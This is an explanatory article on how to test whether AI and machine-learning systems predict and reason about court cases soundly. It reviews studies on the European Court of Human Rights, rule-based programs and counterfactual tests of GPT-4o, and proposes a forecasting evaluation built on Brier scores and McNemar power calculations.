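Santosh and colleagues examined whether a model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights relied on legal grounds. The passages that influenced the model matched an expert's choices only slightly better than chance. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) report that lawyers disagreed with methods that pick out such passages in cases from the same court.

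Language models can write explanations for their predictions, which a lawyer can check. Medvedeva and McBride say a useful explanation must be based on law, concern a future judgment, and have been tested for soundness. In 2023 they knew of no system that met all three conditions. They think a lawyer could do without such explanations, since she should supply her own, but a person with no lawyer could hardly make sense of an unexplained prediction.

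Raina and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4 gave sound reasons in 30 recent cases about freedom of expression (Article 10 of the European Convention). The European Court of Human Rights handles these cases in four steps, asking whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the state had a legitimate aim, and whether the interference was necessary in a democratic society.

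The model had to write an assessment and then predict whether the court found a violation. One prompt gave only basic instructions. A second prompt described the four steps as a legal expert would take them. A third had the model work out the steps from the court's guide to Article 10. Three senior law students trained in the court's case law then compared the model's assessments for 22 of the cases with the court's reasoning and rated the assessments from 1 to 5.

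| Prompt | Comprehensiveness | Conciseness | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 3.95 | 3.87 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.38 | 77% |
| Court's guide | 4.22 | 4.10 | 77% |
| Always "violation" | | | 77% |

The expert's steps produced the best reasoning but did not improve accuracy. Across all 60 rated assessments, the correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08. Comprehensiveness averaged 4.27 in assessments that reached the right outcome and 4.20 in those that reached the wrong one.

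The differences in accuracy in the table mean very little. The court found a violation in 17 of the 22 cases, so always answering "violation" gets 17 right. Two of the prompts also got 17, and the third got 18. With so few errors, a real link between reasoning and accuracy would be hard to detect. If the 60 assessments were independent, the data would be compatible with correlations from about -0.18 to 0.33, and the true range is wider because the assessments concern only 22 cases.

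The ratings are also noisy. The students were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most scores were near the top of the scale, and agreement on comprehensiveness was only 0.09 after correcting for chance. The experiment found no link between reasoning and accuracy, but noisy ratings pull correlations towards zero, so the correlation of 0.08 does not establish that the two are unrelated.

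In the experiment, the model was hardly more accurate than a program that always gives the same answer, even though it had the court's own facts and list of precedents, and perhaps some of the judgments in its training data.

The mistakes in the reasoning are more informative than the averages. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. Following the expert's steps, GPT-5.4 wrote that the facts "strongly" supported a finding that the interference was unlawful. An unlawful interference is already a violation, so a lawyer who believed this would have stopped there, but the model went on to the next step. Part of its error is excusable, because the court accepted that the interference was lawful after neither side disputed it, and the model had no access to the parties' arguments.

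The model's error at the last step was less excusable. It missed the practical point, accepted by the court, that prison staff cannot be expected to check large bundles of photocopies for hidden messages. Raina and colleagues found the same weakness in other cases. The model's answers nearly always included the four steps, but the final weighing of interests was thin.

Using language models as raters would allow much larger studies. Three models that graded the same assessments agreed with one another far more than the students agreed among themselves, but the models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. All three models may give high scores to the same features of legal writing, ones that lawyers do not value.

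Even a good written assessment would leave doubt about how the model reached its answer. GPT-5.4 used between 1,700 and 3,500 tokens of internal reasoning per case. OpenAI does not disclose this reasoning, and the model may have written the assessment to justify an answer it had already reached.

### Programs with the rules written in

That doubt does not arise when a programmer writes the legal rules into the system, because the stated reasons are the steps that produced the answer. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. These programs usually describe a case by its factors, which are legally relevant patterns of fact such as "the government caused unreasonable delays".

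Collenette and colleagues wrote a program for cases on the right to a fair trial (Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights), using the court's own guidance. The program is organized as a tree with the verdict at the top. Below the verdict are issues, such as whether the hearing was fair and public, then the factors that settle each issue, and finally yes-or-no questions that the user answers. The program combines the answers by fixed logical rules and prints the path it took.

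The researchers read 30 judgments, half of which found violations, and answered the questions by hand. The program matched the court in 29. Including ten cases from an earlier version, it matched the court in 97% of 40 cases. The researchers traced the one error, in *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, to a single wrong answer about whether the government had caused unreasonable delays. Errors are rarely that easy to trace in a neural network.

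They compare the 97% with the 84% that Aletras and colleagues reached on Article 6 cases in 2016. The comparison is unfair to the 2016 classifier, which had only the text of the judgments. For the program, a person had already read each judgment and answered questions such as "Was there equality of arms?" (whether both sides had a fair chance to present their case) and "Was the case conducted in a reasonable time?"

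Medvedeva and McBride object that only a judge can settle such questions with authority, so the user has to supply part of the decision that the program is meant to predict. In the drain case, a similar program for unfair dismissal would ask whether the employer had a fair reason. In November 2025 the manager could only have given his own opinion, and after the hearing the answer would have settled most of the claim.

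The objection is right about forecasting, but it is weaker against the claim that the program reasons legally, because applying the law to settled facts is part of legal reasoning and the program does this openly. The program does not find the facts, which was the hard part of the drain case. The 97% is therefore mostly evidence that the written rules match the court's practice.

The objection is also weaker for some questions than for others. Collenette and colleagues built a second program to help applicants judge whether the court would accept their complaint at all. Applicants can check the answers to many of its questions themselves, such as whether everyone has signed page 13 of the form. Other questions, such as whether a remedy in the national courts had a reasonable chance of success, still require a lawyer. Most of the 14 lawyers who tried the program found it useful, but the researchers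 did not check its recommendations against the court's decisions.

One remedy is to have a trained model answer the contested questions instead of the user. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, trained models to assign factors to European human rights cases that people had annotated. But someone would then have to check whether the model finds an unreasonable delay because of how many months passed or because of how the court words such cases.

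### Changing one thing in the case

A researcher can also learn what a decision depends on, without trusting any stated reasons, by changing one feature of a case and seeing whether the decision changes. The decision should change with the governing law but not with legally irrelevant features.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, used an appeal based on a real one from the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether a person can be guilty of aiding war crimes without specifically directing the help towards them. Spamann and Klöhn had already given the case to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Half received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and the others received one that favoured reversing it. Participants also read about either a remorseful defendant who later worked for reconciliation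 or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. The defendant's remorse had no bearing on the legal question.

Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table gives the share of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the group differences they report.

| Version | GPT-4o | Federal judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent favours upholding | 98% | 65% | 92% |
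| Precedent favours reversing | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Remorseful defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unrepentant defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

GPT-4o and the students responded to the precedent and hardly at all to the defendant's character, while the judges did the opposite. Unlike an accuracy score, this evidence links the model's decision to the law it received.

Following the precedents is still modest evidence of reasoning, because they decided exactly the question on appeal and a model needs to do little more than recognise that they apply. GPT-4o also upheld the conviction in three quarters of its runs when the precedent supported overturning it. It may tend to uphold convictions in general, or its training data may have included the tribunal's 2014 ruling that specific direction is unnecessary.

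None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it had apparently influenced some of them. Three gave reasons that supported the opposite result from the one they chose. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence of what drove a decision, whether a person or a model made it.

In another run, Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, rather than decide the case itself. It predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in every version of the case. Only 40% of the actual judges upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction when precedent favoured upholding it. GPT-4o therefore predicted these judges poorly, although its own decisions depended more on precedent than theirs did. A classifier trained on the judges' votes would have learned to use the defendant's remorse and would have scored better as a result.

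Posner and Saran repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. In 13 of these runs, the precedent pushed decisions in the expected direction. In three runs, sympathy had the same effect as it had on the judges, and in one it had the opposite effect. GPT-4.1's decisions went against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another, where sympathy also affected them. This change makes it hard to conclude that the model has a consistent way of deciding. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed the sympathetic details because it received shortened versions of some documents. But they also report that those details were in the facts and briefs, which it received in full.

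They argue that GPT-4o is a worse judge than the professionals because it decides like a student and students are worse judges. This does not follow for the task at hand, since students may lack a judge's experience and still be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact. The deeper disagreement is about whether good judges sometimes depart from the rules to avoid a bad result, and one war crimes appeal cannot settle that.

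*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) uses 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. It keeps each case the same but varies how convincing the advocates are. Language models write the arguments for each side, and another model decides. A fair judge must be open to persuasion, so some change in the decisions is healthy, but a judge who always sides with the better advocate is not really deciding the case.

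Suttle and Lillis chose these appeals because at least one judge dissented in each, so competent judges had disagreed and there is no uncontroversial right answer. Outcome accuracy is a poor measure of reasoning in such cases, because a system that reproduced a dissenting judge's argument step by step would get the outcome wrong.

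## Evaluation designs that would separate the explanations

Researchers have studied outcome leakage, base rates, remembered results and reasoning in separate experiments, with different courts, models and scores. To measure how much each one contributes to a system's accuracy, a team would have to test that system on one set of cases and change one factor at a time. The evaluation would need two parts, one that tests forecasting on undecided cases and one that tests reasoning on cases where experts already agree about the right answer.

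### Forecasts on pending cases

Medvedeva and McBride proposed the basic forecasting test in 2023. Researchers gather documents from pending cases, have the system predict the results, and wait for the judgments. They called this "the most dependable method to safeguard against flawed test results", although it takes longer than any test on old cases.

They also published a checklist for anyone building such a system. The table applies it to one possible test, using the European Court of Human Rights.

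| Checklist item | A choice that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Who will use the system | An applicant without a lawyer |
| Purpose and stage | Deciding whether to settle, soon after the court sends the complaint to the government |
| Data available to the user at that stage | The court's summary of the complaint and its questions to the government |
| Whether the user needs explanations | Yes, and they must rest on law, since the applicant has no lawyer to supply them |
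| Possible harms | An applicant gives up a good complaint because of a wrong prediction |
| Wider effects | People settle or sue according to the forecast and pay less attention to the legal merits |

The team would then work through the following steps:

1. Take every case that the court communicates during a fixed period, so that nobody can pick the interesting or easy ones.
2. Save the documents as they stand on the day of the prediction.
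3. Fix the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of runs. Kapoor and colleagues point out that merely reordering the solved examples in a prompt can change a model's performance by more than ten percentage points.
4. Record a probability for each claim, and deposit the file with an outside body that dates it and keeps it sealed. A published forecast could affect settlement talks.
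5. When the court rules, have someone who has not seen the predictions record the outcomes.

### What the forecasts have to beat

The majority baseline is the easiest comparison, but the team has to use earlier cases to choose the outcome the baseline always predicts, because nobody knows in advance which outcome will be most common. The baseline's accuracy also changes from year to year, as it did in the 2021 comparison of early and late documents.

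A stronger baseline is a metadata-only model, which receives only details such as the respondent state, the articles involved and the type of applicant, and learns from past cases how often each combination succeeds. If the full system does no better, reading the documents has not improved its predictions beyond those base rates. A claims-only model receives the text of the complaints without any account of what happened. If the full system outperforms both models, it is using information in the facts that helps predict the outcome.

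Lawyers should receive the same documents and also give probabilities. For a fair comparison, they also need the past success rates and some solved cases, which the law students in the tribunal study by Watson and colleagues did not have. Such comparisons are rare. Jacob de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022) reported that deep learning predicted Brazilian federal appeals better than human experts did. Their study is one of the 12 that Medvedeva and McBride found to use suitable data, and its MCC was only 0.37.

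There is far more human data for the US Supreme Court. Josh Blackman, a law professor, launched the prediction league FantasySCOTUS in 2009. *Crowdsourcing Accurately and Robustly Predicts Supreme Court Decisions*, by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, analysed more than 600,000 predictions by over 7,000 participants in a multi-year tournament. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026), the league's best players predicted up to 85% of cases correctly.

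The best players are a poor benchmark, though. Suppose 1,000 players each have a 70% chance of being right on each case. In a term of 56 cases, about five of them would reach 85% by luck. The team should therefore name its human forecasters before the test starts, or use the average of the whole crowd.

### Scoring each claim

The Brier score suits this test because it uses the probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between forecast and result, with a successful claim counted as 1 and a failed one as 0. The table shows three invented forecasts for the drain case, made in November 2025. The unfair dismissal claim later succeeded and the notice pay claim failed.

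| Forecaster | Unfair dismissal | Notice pay | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the documents | 70% | 40% | (0.09 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.125 |
| Gives every claim the same chance | 40% | 40% | (0.36 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.26 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 80% | (0.0025 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.32 |

The last two forecasters have the same accuracy because each was on the right side of 50% for one claim out of two. The overconfident one has the worse Brier score because it was nearly sure of a claim that failed. A forecaster that always answered 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25.

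A forecaster cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or by hedging. If a claim's true chance of success is $p$ and the forecaster states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. Accuracy lacks it, because a forecaster who says 51% gets the same credit as one who says 99%.

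The team should average the scores for claims within each case before averaging across cases, or a dispute with twelve claims will count twelve times as much as a dispute with one. It also has to define success in advance. The manager in the drain case won a claim but received a small sum, so someone deciding whether to settle would also want a forecast of the amount.

### How many cases the test needs

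Two forecasters who predict the same cases will agree on most of them, and those cases cannot show which forecaster is better. McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, therefore uses only the cases that one forecaster got right and the other got wrong. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives a plain account of it, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) calls it the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same data. If one forecaster alone is right in $b$ cases and the other alone in $c$ cases, the test calculates

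$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two were equally good.

In Stiglitz's forecasts for the Supreme Court's 2024 term, his model correctly predicted seven affirmances that the rule of always predicting "reverse" missed, and the rule got two reversals right that the model missed. The model's nine-point lead over 56 cases is not significant at the 5% level, because McNemar's statistic is $(7-2)^2/9=2.8$, below the required 3.84.

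To plan a new study, let $d$ be the share of cases on which exactly one of the two forecasters is right, and $g$ the gain in accuracy that the team wants to be able to detect. The number of cases it needs is

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d}+0.84\sqrt{d-g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. Medical researchers use the same formula to compare two screening tools on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*.

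Detecting a five-point gain when the forecasters disagree on 20% of cases takes $n=(0.877+0.373)^2/0.0025=625$ cases, or about 630 with a small margin. In a test of 630 cases, the forecasters would disagree on 126. With a five-point gain, the system's expected lead is about 32 cases, and it needs a lead of 22 to pass. Chance typically moves the lead by about 11 cases either way, so the system would pass roughly four times out of five.

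The choice of test also matters a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the exact conditional version is noticeably worse at detecting real differences than the ordinary version above.

Feldman counted 56 signed Supreme Court decisions in the 2025 term. At that rate, collecting the 630 cases needed to detect a five-point gain would take about eleven terms. In that time, the court would probably gain new justices and developers would replace the model many times. A single term would give only about a one in eight chance of detecting a real five-point gain. Detecting a ten-point gain would take about 155 cases, or nearly three terms.

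Other courts would supply enough cases much sooner. At the pace of the 2021 comparison, a little over a year of the European court's decisions would be enough. Counting claims instead of cases does not make up for a small court's low caseload, because claims in the same dispute tend to succeed or fail together. The team should also name its main comparison in advance. If it tests against four opponents and reports the best result, the 5% limit on false positives no longer holds.

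### The same cases with the judge's facts

After the court rules, the team can run the same model on other descriptions of the same cases. The model must be unchanged and have no web search, even with a date filter, because the rulings are now public.

Four inputs would separate the main explanations for a higher score. The scores in this table are invented.

| Input | Accuracy | Likely reason for the rise from the row above |
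|---|---|---|
| The court's early summary | 64% | |
| Both sides' full submissions before the ruling | 69% | Information that arrived during the case |
| The judge's facts without outcome-revealing phrases | 77% | The judge's findings and choice of facts |
| The judge's facts in full | 81% | Wording that reveals the result |

The second row, which the 2021 comparison lacked, separates the effect of missing evidence from the effect of the ruling.

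The last step gives only a lower bound on the effect of revealing wording, because some of that effect will remain in the third row. In the masking experiments, models could sometimes infer what the researchers had removed. A classifier trained on past cases also needs separate training for each kind of input. Otherwise a low score on early summaries might only mean that it had never learned from such texts.

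### Changing one fact or one rule

The reasoning test can use facts that a judge has already settled, because it asks only whether the model applies the law to them. Lawyers would take a decided case, write several versions that each differ in one respect, and agree on the right answers before any model sees them. For the unfair dismissal claim in the drain case, the versions might look like this:

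| Version | Change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | The claim succeeds |
| Decisive fact | The firm's letter accepts the manager's notice and asks him to work it | The claim fails, because nobody dismissed him |
| Irrelevant fact | The firm repairs roofs | The claim succeeds |
| Changed rule | By law, refusing to let a worker serve out his notice is not a dismissal | The claim fails |

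A model that had memorized the published judgment, or had learned that such claims usually succeed, would answer "succeeds" every time and get two of the four wrong. The near misses for the invented welfare benefit use the same idea. In the changed-rule version, the prompt has to state the new rule and tell the model to follow it. A model that has learned employment law well could fail by giving the answer under the real rule.

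A model should get credit for a pair only when it answers both versions correctly. A program that always answers "succeeds" gets half of the individual answers right in the decisive-fact pairs but no complete pair. It can get both versions of an irrelevant-fact pair right without changing its answer, so those pairs should be scored alongside the decisive-fact pairs. The changed fact should turn a loss into a win in half of the decisive-fact pairs and a win into a loss in the other half, so that a general leaning towards one side does not help.

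The war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran used is a template for varying the law and an irrelevant trait together, which can show whether the trait matters more when the law favors one side than when it favors the other. Each version needs repeated runs at more than one randomness setting, as in their study.

Another useful change is to remove the right answer. Demir did this in 1,670 of 5,314 multiple-choice questions about what earlier US cases had held, adding "none of these" as a sixth option. A model that picks the holding with the most similar wording will then choose a wrong one. A similar test for outcomes would delete a fact that the rule depends on, such as the firm's reply to the manager, and credit the model for answering that the facts do not settle the claim.

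### Grading the reasons blind

Experts would also grade the written reasons, without knowing who wrote them, what the court decided or which version of the case was the original. They should grade the model's reasons alongside the court's own and some by practising lawyers, all in the same format and at a similar length. If graders rate the court's reasons no higher than the model's, either the model reasons well or the graders cannot tell good reasons from fluent ones.

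To find out which explanation is right, the team could insert errors into sound assessments, such as a rule that does not apply, and check how many graders notice. This would also help with a problem in the ratings Raina and colleagues collected, where nearly every score was near the top of the scale.

Specific questions would probably work better than a general score out of five. Raina and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 often gave vague conclusions where the court was firm, and relied on national rulings that a higher court had overturned. A grader can mark each of these faults as present or absent. Some checks need no expert, such as comparing which paragraphs of the facts the model and the court cited. The model cited about 21 per case and the court about 13. The model never cited a paragraph that did not exist, and it cited most of those the court had relied on, but it also cited others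 that the court had not.

Evaluators can check the graded reasons against the changed cases. If the model writes that the claim succeeds because the firm refused to let the manager work his notice, its answer should change in a version where the firm lets him. If the answer stays the same, that reason did not determine it.

### What different results would mean

No single score settles which explanation is right, so the team would look at combinations of results.

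| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Forecasts from early documents only match the metadata-only model | The system has learned how often each kind of case succeeds |
| Forecasts match the claims-only model and beat metadata | The system uses the type of complaint, and the facts add little |
| Forecasts beat both, in more than one court | The documents contain a signal about the particular case |
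| Neither the system nor the lawyers beat metadata | The early documents may not contain enough to go on |
| Scores rise with both sides' submissions and no further with the judge's facts | Early forecasts were weak because information was missing |
| Scores rise only with the judge's facts, and fall back when revealing phrases go | The system relies on outcome-revealing wording |
| Scores rise only with the judge's facts and stay high without those phrases | The judge's findings, choice of facts or remaining traces help the system |
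| Scores are high on old cases and much lower on comparable pending ones | The model remembers results |
| Forecasts are good, but the answer ignores decisive facts | The system forecasts without applying the rule |
| Answers follow decisive facts but not a changed rule | The model knows the existing law but does not reliably apply a rule it is given |
| Answers follow facts and rules, but forecasts are weak | The model can apply the law, and the results depend on evidence or discretion it cannot foresee |
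| Answers are right, but experts reject the reasons | The stated reasons are not a reliable account of how the model got there |

Each row supports an explanation but does not prove it. A system could also show several patterns at once. For example, it might use metadata in routine cases and, in the rest, wording that reveals the outcome.

### Obstacles

Getting the documents is the biggest practical difficulty. Medvedeva and McBride report that access to court records varies by country and is sometimes available only in person, only for higher courts or only for a fee. A law firm could run the test on its own written submissions, but the sample would contain only the kinds of case the firm accepts. A court could run the system on its own computers and release only the scores, which would protect the parties but prevent outsiders from checking the inputs.

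The wait is also long, because the European court often takes years to decide a case after communicating it. The team could start with older cases that are still pending, but slow cases would then be overrepresented. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* found that easy cases end sooner, so the first few hundred rulings may make the system look more accurate than it is. The team should decide beforehand what share of the cases must finish before it reports results.

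Settlements reduce the sample. If 34% of cases settle, as that study recorded, the team must start with about 950 cases to end up with 630 rulings. If two thirds settle, it needs nearly 1,900. The team should also ask for two probabilities: the chance that a claim reaches a ruling, and the chance that it succeeds if it does. The first is scored on all cases and the second only on those decided. Since a private settlement can look like a dismissal in the court file, the team may have to ask the parties what happened.

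The recorded forecasts will still be valid when the judgments arrive, but they will probably describe a model that few people use. The team could add newer models to the test for cases still pending, and compare models only on the cases both predicted. The later runs with the judge's facts are harder to arrange, because a company may have withdrawn or altered the original model. At least one system should therefore have downloadable weights that the team can store.

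Kapoor and colleagues note that many legal tasks have no single correct answer, because reasonable people can choose different strategies. Evaluators could therefore keep only the changed cases on which several lawyers independently agree, and report how many they dropped. This would limit the test to fairly settled law. On contested points, graders could judge whether a competent lawyer could defend the argument, even if it doesn't reach the court's conclusion.

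### Existing pieces of the design

Several projects already do part of this work.

| Project | What it provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Open's Supreme Court challenge | A public contest between people and language models on pending cases | Routine cases, since it covers only some of the most important ones |
| Stiglitz's live forecasts | Probabilities from documents that end with the oral argument | Enough cases per term |
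| Stillwell and Harrington | Four models on every case argued in one term | Enough cases per term |
| The National Law Review's test | The same documents and prompt for three legal systems before the ruling | More than one case |
| Zhang and Stadie's control set | 90 legal cases decided after February 2026 | Protection against newer models that may know the results |
| *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* | Over 100,000 cases with dated filings and settlement as an outcome | Predictions made before the cases ended |

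The European court's communicated cases are probably the easiest place to begin, because the early summary and the later ruling are both public, the court rules on each complaint separately, and enough cases finish each year. The main gap is the second input in the four-way comparison, the submissions both sides made before the ruling, which a team would have to get from the court or the parties.
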